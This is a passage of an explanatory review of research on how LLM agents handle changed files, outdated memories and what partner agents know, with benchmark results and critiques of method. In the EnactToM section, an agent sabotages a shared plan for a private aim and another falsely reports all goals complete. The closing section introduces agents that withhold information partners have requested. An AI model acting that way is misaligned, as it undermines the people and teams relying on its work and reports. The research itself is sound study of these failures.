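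Concord used 46.4% fewer tokens than the diff and 9% fewer than no help. It can use fewer tokens than no help because the agent sometimes takes fewer steps, and each step sends the context to the model again. With Claude Sonnet 5, for example, the agent averaged 4.03 steps with Concord and 4.40 without help. Concord still used 55% more tokens than the runs in which the files never changed, so recovering from a change took extra tokens even when every answer was correct.

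### Why an alert repairs so little

The alert told the agent that a file had changed. It didn't say what had changed or whether it mattered, and the old text stayed in the context. To benefit, the agent had to read the file again, and often it didn't. Liu and colleagues examined the GLM 5.2 runs in detail:

| What happened after the change | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The agent saw an alert and read a file again | 17 of 18 |
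| The agent saw an alert and did not read again | 2 of 8 |
| The alert came only as the agent tried to answer, and it did not read again | 4 of 14 |

The agents that didn't re-read got 6 of 22 right (27%), no better than the 15 of 40 (38%) that GLM 5.2 got right with no alert. The alert seems to have helped only by prompting another read. But agents may have re-read more often on easier questions, so forcing a read in every task might not raise the success rate to the 17 in 18 seen when agents did re-read. Timing also mattered, because in 14 tasks the agent had already settled on an answer when the alert came.

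A stronger model showed much the same pattern in a different setting. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) had agents book clinic appointments in simulated office software. After the agent had seen where a session would take place, the location changed in the booking system. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in 0 of 16 tasks when the confirmation page showed nothing extra, in 2 of 16 when the page carried a reminder to check and a link to the original record, and in 15 of 16 when it also showed the current location. The agent could have checked the original record in all three conditions.

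Opus 5 does sometimes look without a reminder. In a second task, the agent had to approve insurance claims, and the policy's limit changed after it had read the policy. The correct amount was

approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit).

If a customer claims 900 with a deductible of 100 and the limit has fallen from 1,000 to 600, the agent should approve 600. An agent using the old limit would approve 800. Opus 5 re-checked the policy on its own and got all 10 claims right. Claude Sonnet 5 got 1 of 10 right, and 9 of 10 when the approval page showed the current policy. That improvement was no longer statistically significant after Kadu and colleagues corrected for all the tests in their paper. The samples are small and the two tasks differ in many ways, so it isn't clear why Opus 5 re-checked here but not at the clinic, though the cause can't be a general inability to re-check.

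A reminder can work very well when the agent knows that it lacks something. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave two agents half a calculation each and a shared store for results, without telling either agent that the other existed. GPT-6 Astra agents listed the store's contents at the start, found it empty, and saved their own halves. That listing was then out of date, because the store now held the partner's half. In all 50 runs with the instruction "check your workspace again before submitting", agents read an entry written by another agent. Without the instruction, they did so in 1 of 50 runs, because they didn't look a second time.

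The difference from the clinic may come from what the agents already had. An agent with half a calculation can't finish without the other half, so it knows what to look for when it checks again. The booking agent already had a location that seemed good. As with the household observations in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, an outdated value doesn't give an agent the reason to look that a missing one would.

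When the current information is already in an agent's context, the agent may only need to know which version to trust. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) examines the files in which developers describe a project's conventions for coding agents. If the file says to use one method of printing messages and all the existing code uses another, agents mostly follow the outdated file. This is likely because the harness presents the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Adding one sentence saying that existing code takes precedence when the two disagree led agents to follow the code in nine out of ten choices across 40 projects, without anyone having to find the outdated line first.

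That sentence would hardly have helped the agents in Liu and colleagues' test, because their contexts held only the altered fact until they read the file again. It also works only if the code is right. If A had updated the instruction file to require UTC but hadn't yet changed the code, the sentence would lead B to follow the outdated code.

### What the Concord test leaves out

Concord's perfect scores come from 40 tasks per model. If its true failure rate were 7%, it would still get 40 out of 40 about once in twenty attempts, assuming the tasks are independent. More importantly, Liu and colleagues designed the test so that a fact the agent needed would change at the worst possible moment. The test therefore measures how well an agent recovers from such a change, not how often one happens in ordinary work. It also doesn't measure how agents cope with many alerts about irrelevant changes,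 which could be common in a busy project.

The agents could only search files, read them and answer, so they could not use a command line or run tests. This may make the "no help" scores too low, since failing tests would give a coding agent another sign that something had changed. The setup may also overstate how well Concord works, because the tested version monitors only one editing tool and would miss changes that a developer made in a text editor or an agent made from the command line. Monitoring the file system more broadly could catch these changes, but Liu and colleagues have not yet tested this.

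Another peculiarity is that the right answer was always the original one. HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia, so a model may have known some of the answers from its training and given them despite the altered file. Training wouldn't help in this way with private code, because B can't have learned from it that a courier firm in Berlin has just switched to UTC.

Finally, the test involved one agent and one kind of source. Coding agents often draw on several sources at once, such as the files themselves, a searchable index of function names, and a map of which functions call which. *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (2026) points out that these sources don't all update together. If B asked about the date function at 10:06, it might get the new code from the file along with a list of callers from before the change. Such a mixture can be more misleading than a fully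 outdated answer, because its most visible parts look current. The paper proposes holding back the new version until every source is ready. Until then, the service either makes the agent wait or gives it a complete old version, which is at least consistent and can be labeled as stale.

### Memories that expire without anyone saying so

Concord can detect that a file has changed because the new contents differ from the old. A fact that has gone out of date without anyone editing it is harder to detect. The firm's announcement of a second depot doesn't mention the collection rule or its 14:00 deadline, but any code that assumes a single time zone may now be wrong.

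*STALE* tests whether models recognise such consequences, using conversations between a user and a personal assistant. In one example, a user says they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions having broken a leg. The second message doesn't contradict the first, but the assistant should no longer recommend a cycle route. The benchmark contains 400 such scenarios, set within conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, the new message concerns the same fact as the old one, as when someone who lived in Seattle sets up utilities in Portland. In the other half, the new message concerns something else that affects the old fact, as with the broken leg.

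Each scenario has three questions. In the cyclist scenario, the first asks directly whether the user still cycles to work. The second is a request for a maintenance plan for the bike that the user rides every day, worded as if the old fact were still true. The third is a request for a commuting plan, with no mention of the bike or the leg. The table shows results for the best of the nine ordinary models and for CUPMEM, an experimental memory system built for the same study.

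| What the agent must do | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | Gemini 3.1 Pro, related fact | CUPMEM, same fact | CUPMEM, related fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say that the old fact has expired | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| Reject a request that assumes the old fact | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| Apply the new situation unprompted | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |
| Average of all six | 55.2% | | 68.0% | |

When asked directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always answered correctly that someone had moved house, yet it accepted the outdated premise in most requests that contained one. The same failure could affect teams of agents, because their requests to each other also contain assumptions. If another agent asked B to "add a Sunday deadline, in Berlin time like the others", B would have to question whether the others are in Berlin time rather than just add the deadline.

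The models date from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones have appeared since. The subject is also a person's life rather than shared code. With shared code, B could at least open the file and check.

The memory system LightMem often answered wrongly even when it had found the new information. It retrieved the newer evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions, but its answer was wrong in 56% of those cases. For requests with a false premise, it was wrong in 99%. LightMem could also have updated the old memory earlier, when the new evidence first came in. Its search then brought up the old memory in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those old memories for updating.

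*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses "state drift" to describe cases where an agent acts on an old version of a fact even though the current one is in its context. Better retrieval can't fix these cases because the agent already has the current fact. Extra reasoning didn't help either in a small test, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 84% of 50 questions correctly without a reasoning trace and 76% with one, a difference that could easily be chance. Keeping an explicit record of the current state did improve results on the same task.

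CUPMEM takes that approach. When new information arrives, a language model decides whether to keep each memory it might affect, mark it as stale, replace it or mark the matter as unknown. It also searches related areas, so news of a broken leg leads it to check memories about commuting. Later answers can treat only the memories that are still valid as true of the present. *PACMI* (2026) similarly tracks which memories depend on which, and keeps expired ones as history, because it is still true that the user used to cycle to work. Concord has no such links between observations and the plans that depend on them.

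With GPT-4o mini as its language model, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from recognising expired facts and rejecting false premises. When the agent had to take the new situation into account without a cue, it still failed more than half the time, even though the system had already separated the old memories from the new.

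## Keeping track of who knows what

Concord can check B's copy of the date function against the file, but it can't check A's belief about B this way, because no file lists what B knows. A has to infer what B knows from whether B was present when something changed and, if not, whether B heard about it later.

### A conversation that someone leaves

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) tests this ability with small talk. A language model wrote the benchmark's 256 conversations, in which people join and leave while the others keep talking. In one, Kailey goes to get a coffee, and the others discuss Linda's new dog, a golden retriever. Nobody mentions the breed again after Kailey returns. The tested model reads the whole conversation, so, like a child who hears the story of Maxi's chocolate, it has to keep what it knows separate from what the character knows.

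The benchmark has six types of question about each such fact:

| Question type | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, free answer | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | She doesn't know |
| Belief, two options | The same question, with a choice between "a golden retriever" and "she doesn't know" | She doesn't know |
| Who can answer, list | Who knows the answer to "What breed is Linda's dog?" | Linda, David, Sally |
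| Who can answer, yes or no | Does David know the answer? | Yes |
| Who has the information, list | Linda has a golden retriever. Who knows this? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Who has the information, yes or no | Does Kailey know this? | No |

All six depend on who was there when the breed came up. Kim and colleagues also made the wrong answers to the belief questions share more words with the conversation than the right ones do, so a model can't succeed by matching words.

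The strict score leaves out the free answer and counts a set of questions only if the model gets all the others right. It is meant to identify models that answer some versions correctly without a stable record of who knows what. If a model got each of the five remaining types right 90% of the time, and its errors were unrelated, its strict score would be only 59%. A model that had worked out who was present would tend to get a whole set right or a whole set wrong. The human volunteers came close to that pattern, scoring 90.6% on who could answer, 90.6% on who had the information, and 87.5% on everything together.

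### From 12 to 67

A rerun in 2026 used 174 of the benchmark's 870 sets, chosen to keep the original mix of questions and conversation lengths. GPT-5.5 did best, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60.

| Who answered | Strict score |
|---|---|
| Humans, 2023 | 87.5 |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 rerun | 67.4 |
| Flan-T5 XL, after training on other FANToM conversations, 2023 | 53.7 |
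| GPT-4 (June), told to think step by step, 2023 | 26.6 |
| GPT-4 (October), told to think step by step, 2023 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4, the rerun's baseline from 2023 | 12.3 |

Models have clearly improved, but the rise from 12.3 to 67.4 probably overstates the improvement. GPT-4 scored 26.6 in 2023 when prompted to reason first, which may be the fairer comparison for a current model. The rerun also used a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, to grade the answers, whereas Kim and colleagues had used fixed rules. Those rules may have rejected correct answers with unusual wording, and the new grader can also make mistakes.

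The remaining gap of 20 points is also uncertain. The volunteers got 28 of only 32 sets right, so the true human score could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 95%. They also had fewer chances to make a mistake. A model has to get the yes-or-no questions right as well, but Kim and colleagues didn't ask the volunteers those questions, reasoning that they repeat the lists.

### Too much credit and too little

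The 2026 models made two opposite kinds of error. In one conversation, Josue describes how volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador changed his priorities. Nathaniel arrives afterwards, but Claude Opus 4.8 credited him with knowing about it because Josue had told "the group".

In the other kind of error, the model does not count someone as knowing something without explicit proof that they took it in. In one conversation, Tatianna joins and explains how she has used her own difficulties to help others. Jada replies to her, and Cash is there to hear it. GPT-5.5 still did not update its account of who believed what, because it had no explicit statement to go on. These errors were especially common when the model had to list everyone who knew something, and its lists left people out.

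Kim and colleagues had already seen a trade-off between these two errors. Without step-by-step reasoning, the 2023 models mostly listed too many people. With it, they included fewer people who didn't know, but most models also left out more people who did.

In a team that follows Tambe's rule for sending messages, an agent that overestimates what its partner knows may not report a change the partner has missed, while one that underestimates it sends unnecessary messages. Underestimating is the better error when a mismatch does much more harm than an extra message, although with many agents the unnecessary messages would add up.

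### Errors in the test

Some of the "errors" come from flaws in the benchmark. In one scene, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is present. Elena leaves, Nina arrives and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The question is what Collin believes Nina knows about the tradition. According to the answer key, he believes she doesn't know about it, since she wasn't there. The model answered that he thinks she does, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena, which is at least as good an answer. The mix-up may come from the instructions for generating the conversations, which describe everyone who joins as coming back.

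One objection to the rerun was that a model can fail such an item by following a different but defensible reading of the scene. The benchmark scores answers only by who had access to the information, while the model's answer was based on who Collin thought he was talking to. A test could allow for this by grading the reasoning as well as the answer. The objection is fair for Nina, but it doesn't justify the answer about Nathaniel, since nothing suggests that he had heard Josue's story or that anyone had mistaken him for someone else.

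A more basic limit is that FANToM tests the model only as an observer. The model reads a complete transcript, in which people announce that they are leaving and returning, and then a question tells it whose knowledge to consider. Agent A has no transcript of what agent B has read, and nobody asks A about B's knowledge when it matters. FANToM also selects facts that nobody repeats after the absent person returns, so it is a weak test of whether a model notices that someone has since caught up.

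### How a model connects a belief to a character

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, examined the internal workings of three open models as they read very simple stories. In a typical one, Bob fills an opaque container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. A question follows about what one of them believes a container holds. When neither character can see the other, the models appear to work like this:

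1. The model numbers the characters, containers and drinks in order of appearance. Carla is character 2, and coffee is drink 2.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the numbers of Carla and her container alongside the number of the drink, which ties the three together.
3. When the question mentions Carla and her container, the model copies their numbers to the end of the text and searches for the place where the same numbers are stored. There it finds "drink 2".
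4. It uses "drink 2" to search the story again, and this time it retrieves the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these searches a lookback. To test the account, they used two stories. In the first, the right answer was coffee, the second drink. The other story reversed the order and had new drinks, so the right answer was tea, the first drink. They copied the model's internal activity at the last position in the other story into the same position in the first.

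With activity from after layer 56 of Llama 3 70B, the model answered "tea", so by that stage it had already retrieved the word. With activity from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The account predicts this because those layers contain only "drink 1", which is beer in the first story.

If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model creates another marker that links the two characters. A third kind of lookback then uses the marker to retrieve information about Carla and add it to Bob's beliefs.

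These results suggest that models can have a systematic way to connect beliefs with characters, at least in simple cases. The experiments covered only stories for which the models answered correctly, so they can't explain the failures. The stories also state who can see whom, whereas a reader of FANToM has to infer it from events such as someone leaving for coffee.

The model stores the links as it reads, but it does the final search only when it reaches a question. If agents work the same way, A could have everything it needs to conclude that B is relying on the old date function but never do so, because nothing in its context raises the question. This is speculation, since Prakash and colleagues didn't study agents at work.

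### Choosing the same word

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, replaced the questions with a game in which a player has to act on what its partner knows. The game relies on Schelling points, options that people choose without communicating because each expects the other to find them the obvious choice. Two copies of the same model each receive a profession and a list of four words, and they win if they pick the same word.

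Suppose that player 1 is a tailor, player 2 is a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on who knows what:

| What the players know | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | stitches | It fits both professions |
| The tailor knows the surgeon's profession, but the surgeon doesn't know the tailor's | scalpel | The surgeon has only its own profession to go on, and the tailor can foresee this |
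| Neither knows the other's profession | bicycle | It doesn't depend on either profession |

The instructions tell the players who knows what, whereas in FANToM models have to work this out. In the second case, the tailor reads that the surgeon doesn't know who the tailor is, but does know that the tailor knows the surgeon's profession. The hard part is keeping track of this information and using it.

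Rocca and colleagues ran 1,260 games with 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two cases. Most of the other models made it in less than half of the games even when both players knew everything, and in about 20–30% when only one did. Failures in the second case usually happened because the better-informed player chose "fabric" or "stitches" as if the surgeon knew about the tailor.

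The third case was the hardest. Most models almost always failed unless the prompt told them to consider what the other player knew, and even then they succeeded in only 10–30% of games. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled without that prompt. Typically, at least one player chose the word for its own profession, although it had read that its partner didn't know what that profession was.

An analysis of the models' written reasoning found many errors about what the partner knew and far fewer about what the player itself knew. It also found many games in which the models described both players' knowledge correctly but still failed to coordinate. In Riemer and colleagues' terms, the models had literal theory of mind in those games but lacked functional theory of mind.

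The scoring has a weakness like the one in the Nina scene. A surgeon who sees "fabric" on the list might guess that the other player sews for a living and choose "stitches". If the tailor made a similar guess, the two players would win under their instructions, but Rocca and colleagues would count the match as accidental.

Gemini 3.1 Pro may also have had an advantage. It generated the ten scenarios, including the word lists, so its associations determined which word should fit both professions. It also judged the reasoning of all the models, including itself. It was the only full-size frontier model tested, so the claim that only frontier models can manage the game rests largely on one system. There is also no human score for comparison. The evidence that smaller models fail is more reliable, because many of their errors contradict plain statements in the prompt.

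### Writing the beliefs down

If models lose track of who knows what, an obvious fix is to have them keep a written record. Li, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, tried an early version of this with teams of three GPT-4 agents. The agents searched five rooms for five bombs and defused each by cutting coloured wires in the right order. Each agent had two of the three types of wire cutter, saw only the room it was in, and remembered only the last two rounds. In one condition, the agents updated a written list of beliefs after every observation. For example, after inspecting bomb 1, an agent would change the bomb's listed colour sequence from "unknown" to "red".

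During the game, Li and colleagues also asked the agents whether a teammate knew the result of an action. Human judges checked the answers based on whether the teammate was in the room, had been there before, or had received a message about the result.

| GPT-4 teams | Without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds to finish | 28.3 | 12.3 |
| Actions that the rules allowed | 71.8% | 86.1% |
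| Right about its own knowledge | 80.0% | 97.2% |
| Right about a teammate's knowledge | 60.0% | 80.1% |
| Right about what a teammate thinks it knows | 64.3% | 69.4% |

The record listed facts about the rooms and bombs but not what teammates knew, yet it made agents 20 points more accurate about what their teammates knew. A likely reason is that it helped agents remember the facts themselves. An agent that has forgotten what is in a room can hardly judge whether Charlie knows about it. Current models can keep a whole mission of this size in context, so they would probably gain less. Li and colleagues also ran only three trials per condition.

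The agents had the most trouble when a message was false. In one trial, Alpha told the team that it was moving to Room 8, which it could not reach from its location. The question was whether Charlie thought that Alpha knew what was in Room 8. The message suggested that Charlie would think so, but the game displayed Alpha's actual location, which gave Charlie reason to doubt it. Even with the written record, the agent's answer overlooked that Alpha had never arrived.

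### A record with a place for the partner

Li and colleagues suggested extending the record to teammates' beliefs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration*, built a system that does so, called CoBel-World. It uses a notation similar to K, but with BEL for "believes", because a belief can be false. If Bob tells Alice that he has found an apple in the bedroom, Alice records

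Alice BEL (Bob BEL (apple IN bedroom)).

At the courier firm, the entry that A needs would be

A BEL (B BEL (function RETURNS Berlin time)).

If A also records its own belief that the function returns UTC, the two entries conflict, and A has a reason to write to B.

CoBel-World produces and uses these entries in four steps:

1. Before starting, the agents agree on which kinds of belief matter for the task. One proposes a list, and another reviews it.
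2. After each observation or message, a language model updates the agent's beliefs about the world. It also updates the agent's beliefs about its partner, using the partner's messages and trying to read them from the partner's point of view.
3. The model predicts what is likely to be true next and what the partner will probably do.
4. The agent looks for facts that only one of them knows and for plans that clash, such as both searching the same room. If it finds a problem, it sends a message. Otherwise it gets on with its work.

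Wang and colleagues describe belief updating in CoBel-World as Bayesian in style. Bayesian updating multiplies the probability of each possible state by how likely the new observation would be in that state. CoBel-World prompts a language model for revised beliefs and doesn't calculate any probabilities, so it follows the same order of steps without the mathematical guarantees.

They tested the system on simulated household chores, such as preparing tea, and on moving objects between rooms. They report that it used 64–79% fewer tokens for messages than the strongest rival in each setting and improved efficiency by 4–28%. With GPT-4o, pairs of agents given text descriptions finished the chores in 52 steps on average, compared with 60 for the better rival. Pairs given camera images took 71 steps, compared with 99. The token figures exclude the text that the model generates to update and predict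 beliefs.

Without the formal notation, the agents took 55 steps instead of 52. Without the updating and prediction, they took 68. Most of the gain therefore comes from reasoning about beliefs, and the notation adds little. But the second comparison removed several things at once, including the beliefs about the world, the beliefs about the partner, and the decision whether to send a message, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of the beliefs about the partner.

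In the logs, agents sometimes record something false after receiving a true message. Alice wrote to Bob that she had searched part of the office, would continue there, and would take objects to the bed. Bob recorded that Alice believed the bed was in the office. Her message mentioned both the office and the bed, and the model wrongly connected them. A written error can do more damage than a passing one because the agent bases later predictions and plans on the record.

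In another log, Alice's notes correctly placed Bob in the office, but she went to search it anyway. Wang and colleagues list such errors without saying how often each type occurred.

### When added modules don't help

In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) added two belief modules, separately and together, to three agents in a game about supplying a small city with food, medicine and security. Each of the city's districts uses ten units of each resource per turn, and its health, which starts at 100, falls when supplies run low. With the first module, an agent predicts what its teammates will do. With the second, it writes down its beliefs about the game, and a logic program checks them for contradictions. If the program finds one, the agent gets an explanation and can try again.

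GPT-4o did well with or without the modules, and GPT-3.5 Turbo improved with both. Llama 3.1 8B improved when it predicted its teammates' actions, but got worse when it also had to write down its own beliefs. Weaker models often coordinated badly because they acted on wrong predictions about their teammates.

The study is a weak test of current agents because all five models date from 2024 or earlier, and Kostka and Chudziak ran no significance tests. The agents also took turns and posted their plans where the others could read them, so they had less to infer about their teammates than in most shared work. In CoBel-World, an agent's beliefs about its partner determine whether it sends a message, whereas in this study they were an extra section of the agent's output that it could use or ignore. This may partly explain why the results differ, but the two studies also used different tasks, models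 and rival systems.

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, asking the players to reason about each other reduced accidental matches, but led to successful coordination only for the most capable models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that neither larger models nor the usual reasoning aids reliably improve strategic behaviour towards others. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead in the word game is a partial exception, at least when one or both players know the other's profession.

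The logic check can detect when an agent's beliefs contradict each other or the rules of the game, but it can miss a belief that is merely out of date, and better models would not fix this. If A has recorded that B is working from the old date function, and B then re-reads the file without telling A, the outdated belief would still pass the check because nothing else A has recorded conflicts with it.

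## Telling a partner what it has missed

Suppose A has correctly recorded that the date function returns UTC and that B thinks it returns Berlin time. This doesn't help B until A sends a message. No joint commitment requires A to report this change, so A has to work out for itself that B, among all the agents, needs the news. Before B finishes its rule, A also has to tell it something it can use.

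*EnactToM*, the set of household tasks that Juneja and colleagues published in May 2026, tests this ability directly.

### Private facts and few messages

Each task puts two to four agents, usually three, in a simulated home. The shared instructions are deliberately vague, for example to reset the house for an inspection. Individual agents get the details as private facts, so one may know where an object is and another where it belongs. Every task bars some agents from certain rooms and limits how many messages agents can send. In 57% of tasks, agents can message only certain partners.

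The private facts don't include advice on how to cooperate. An agent may read that it can't enter the hallway, but not that it should wait for a partner's report and pass it on. When Juneja and colleagues allowed such advice, the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. Some teams could evidently relay a fact once they were told who should pass it to whom.

A coding agent writes the tasks, beginning with the goal, which combines physical conditions with the K notation. One example is

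on(bowl, table) ∧ K_0(K_1(on(bowl, table))) ∧ open(cabinet).

The bowl has to be on the table, agent 0 has to know that agent 1 knows this, and the cabinet has to be open. A planning program checks that some sequence of steps leads there:

1. Agent 1 puts the bowl on the table and sees it there, which makes K_1 true.
2. Agent 1 tells agent 0 where the bowl is, using one of its two messages.
3. Agent 1 uses its other message to tell agent 0 that it knows where the bowl is, which makes K_0(K_1) true.
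4. The other agent opens the cabinet.

People would skip step 3, because agent 1 couldn't honestly report the bowl's location without knowing it. The program counts each level separately, so it may reject a few tasks that a sensible team could solve with fewer messages.

The planner has access to every private fact, so its plan shows only that the task is possible. The trial run with all private facts shared shows whether the agents can carry out the task. In this example, only the bowl and the cabinet count towards the functional score, and the question about beliefs comes from the K condition.

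### A picture frame on the wrong cabinet

In one task, a picture frame is on a stool in the closet and belongs on cabinet 43 in the kitchen. Agent 0 knows the right cabinet but can't enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knows about the stool but can't enter the closet. Agent 2 knows neither fact, yet it is the only one that can carry the frame all the way, so it needs one fact from each partner. A failed run went like this:

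| Turn | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Agent 0 looks for objects and moves between rooms. It sends nothing. |
| 5 | Agent 1 tells agent 2 to take the frame from the stool and put it on cabinet 40, which is a guess. |
| 6–10 | Agent 2 does so. Agent 0 works on other parts of the task. |
| 12–13 | Agent 2 reports that the frame is in place, and agent 1 replies that all goals are complete. |
| 16 | Agent 0 asks agent 2 to move the frame to cabinet 43, but the episode is nearly over. |

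Agent 0 could have seen the problem on turn 1. It couldn't enter the kitchen, so a partner would have to place the frame and would need the cabinet's number. Agent 2 needed to know before turn 10 that the frame belonged on cabinet 43, but it didn't learn this until turn 16. Agent 0 still had a message left at that point, so a shortage of messages doesn't explain the delay.

Agent 1 made things worse by passing on a guess as an instruction, which gave agent 2 no reason to doubt it. Agent 1 could have said in the same message that it didn't know which cabinet was right. Instead, it carried on without that fact, like the agents in SyncBench that rarely asked for help.

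### Answering and acting

Juneja and colleagues ran seven models three times each on a standard and a hard set of tasks. The table gives the average success rate for a single run.

| Model | Standard: solved the task | Standard: answered correctly | Hard: solved the task | Hard: answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
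| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |
| Average | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |

No model solved any hard task in all three runs. On the standard set, Gemini-Flash did so for 22.5% of tasks, Gemini-Pro for 12.5%, GPT-5.4 for 5%, and the others for none.

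Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often state what their partners know but can't reliably use that knowledge. Their abstract compares 0.0% for solving hard tasks with 45.0% for answering questions about beliefs. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the first figure requires success in all three runs and the second is an average over single runs. The single-run averages are 5.2% for solving the tasks and 45.0% for answering the questions. When success in all three runs is required, the figures are 0.0% and 16.4%.

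Both gaps are large, but there is almost no gap on the standard tasks, where models solved 18.7% of tasks and answered correctly 19.1% of the time. Both Gemini models acted correctly more often than they answered correctly.

How the tasks were created probably explains part of the difference. The coding agent worked from example tasks, of which models had failed 90% for the hard set and 80% for the standard set. Juneja and colleagues also describe a filter that keeps a task only if the target model fails it when secrets are private and passes it when they are shared. Both steps favour tasks on which models fail to act, but not tasks on which they answer wrongly. Tasks chosen this way will tend to show models answering better than they act, even if models have no general weakness in using what they know.

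Selection doesn't obviously explain why the belief scores more than doubled on the hard set. The questions in that set may be easier. Missing data could also contribute for three models, including DeepSeek-v3.2, because some of their runs never completed and count as failures. Whatever the cause, a score that depends this much on the choice of tasks is a poor measure of how well a model understands its partners in general.

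Models can give the right answer and still fail the task. Gemini-Pro answered correctly in 63.3% of hard runs but solved the task in 6.7%, so in at least 56.6% of runs it answered correctly and failed. But the question comes after the episode, when an agent may know things it didn't know when it had to act, and the question may concern a fact unrelated to the failure. Models can also succeed despite a wrong answer. Gemini-Flash solved the task in 42.5% of standard runs and answered correctly in 27.5%, so this happened in at least 15% of its runs.

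*EnactToM* therefore doesn't show that models generally know more about a partner than they use, although a correct answer about a partner doesn't guarantee suitable action. In some settings, models use this knowledge well. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues gave six frontier models 600 tasks in which they had to make another character believe something by moving objects and directing people. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% and was the only model to beat the human participants, although its performance was less robust when the context changed. Those tasks specified the belief to bring about, whereas agent 0 had to notice unprompted that agent 2's ignorance of the cabinet mattered, which may be harder.

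### How many tasks the results rest on

Juneja and colleagues describe 150 tasks in each set, but their results appear to come from about 40. Every overall figure for success in all three runs is a multiple of 2.5%, or one task in 40. The separate scores for the two task types are consistent with 22 cooperative tasks and 18 tasks with private side-objectives.

The published margins of error point the same way. For Gemini-Pro's 39.2% on the standard set, 40 tasks run three times give a standard error of

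√(0.392 × 0.608 / 120) ≈ 4.5 percentage points,

which matches the published figure. With 150 tasks it would be 2.3.

A model that could reliably solve one hard task in twenty would still have a 13% chance of solving none of 40. The row of zeros also adds little to the single-run averages, since a model that succeeds in 5% of runs will rarely succeed in three consecutive runs. For the two Gemini models and GPT-5.4, the drop in solved tasks from the standard to the hard set is large enough to be meaningful despite the smaller sample, but the differences between models on the hard set are too small.

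### Five kinds of failure

Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failed runs by hand and put 37 of them (93%) down to breakdowns in coordinating who knew what. They sorted these into five types:

| Failure | Share of the 40 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An agent withholds a fact until its partner has acted on a wrong guess | 7 (17.5%) | Agent 0 names the right cabinet on turn 16 |
| An agent does its part but doesn't make sure that the partner who needs to know finds out | 8 (20%) | An agent opens the fridge on turn 3 and never mentions it |
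| An agent wastes scarce messages on the wrong partner or on minor facts | 4 (10%) | An agent twice tries to message a partner it cannot reach |
| An agent ignores its partner's limits | No count given | An agent twice asks a partner to put a bowl in a room that the partner can't enter |
| An agent damages the shared plan for a private aim, or reveals that aim too early | No count given | An agent announces that it will close the fridge, which the team needs open, and does so |

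If each failure has only one label, the two types without counts make up 18 of the 40, or 45%. An unknown share of these are conflicts of goals rather than missed updates. Juneja and colleagues don't report how many people labelled the failures or how often they agreed.

The benchmark also excludes tasks that a fully informed team fails, so a high share of the remaining failures should involve missing information.

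Another problem with the fridge example is that the agent's silence can't by itself have caused the failure. The fridge was open, as the goal required, and the score doesn't depend on which agents knew that. The team may have failed because it still had to find a bottle, as the same agent reported two turns before the end. This matters because failures to pass on what an agent has done are the most common type among those counted.

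Wasted messages show most clearly how agents choose whom to message and what to say. In a task with four agents, agent 3 knew which table a glass belonged on. It tried to tell agent 0, but the simulator replied that it could message only agent 1. Agent 3 then used up its message telling agent 1 that a chest needed closing. It tried agent 0 again, and agent 1 never heard about the table.

When messages are this scarce, sending one means giving up another. Under Tambe's rule, an agent compares sending a single message with staying silent, but agent 3 needed to compare the facts it could send and choose the one whose absence would hurt the team most. Even if it correctly believed that agent 1 lacked both facts, it could still have sent the less useful one.

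Agents also withhold information outside simulated households. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) cites earlier work by Cemri and colleagues, which identified this as a key failure in agent teams and found that new communication rules are often not enough when agents misjudge what their peers need.

### Silence when a partner has asked

An agent can also withhold a fact that it knows its partner needs. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) uses a game in which agents don't need to infer what their partners know. Ten copies of a model complete tasks that each require four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. A public directory lists who has what, and agents ask each other openly for what they need. Sending a piece carries no penalty, the sender keeps its own copy, and all agents are instructed to maximise the group's revenue.

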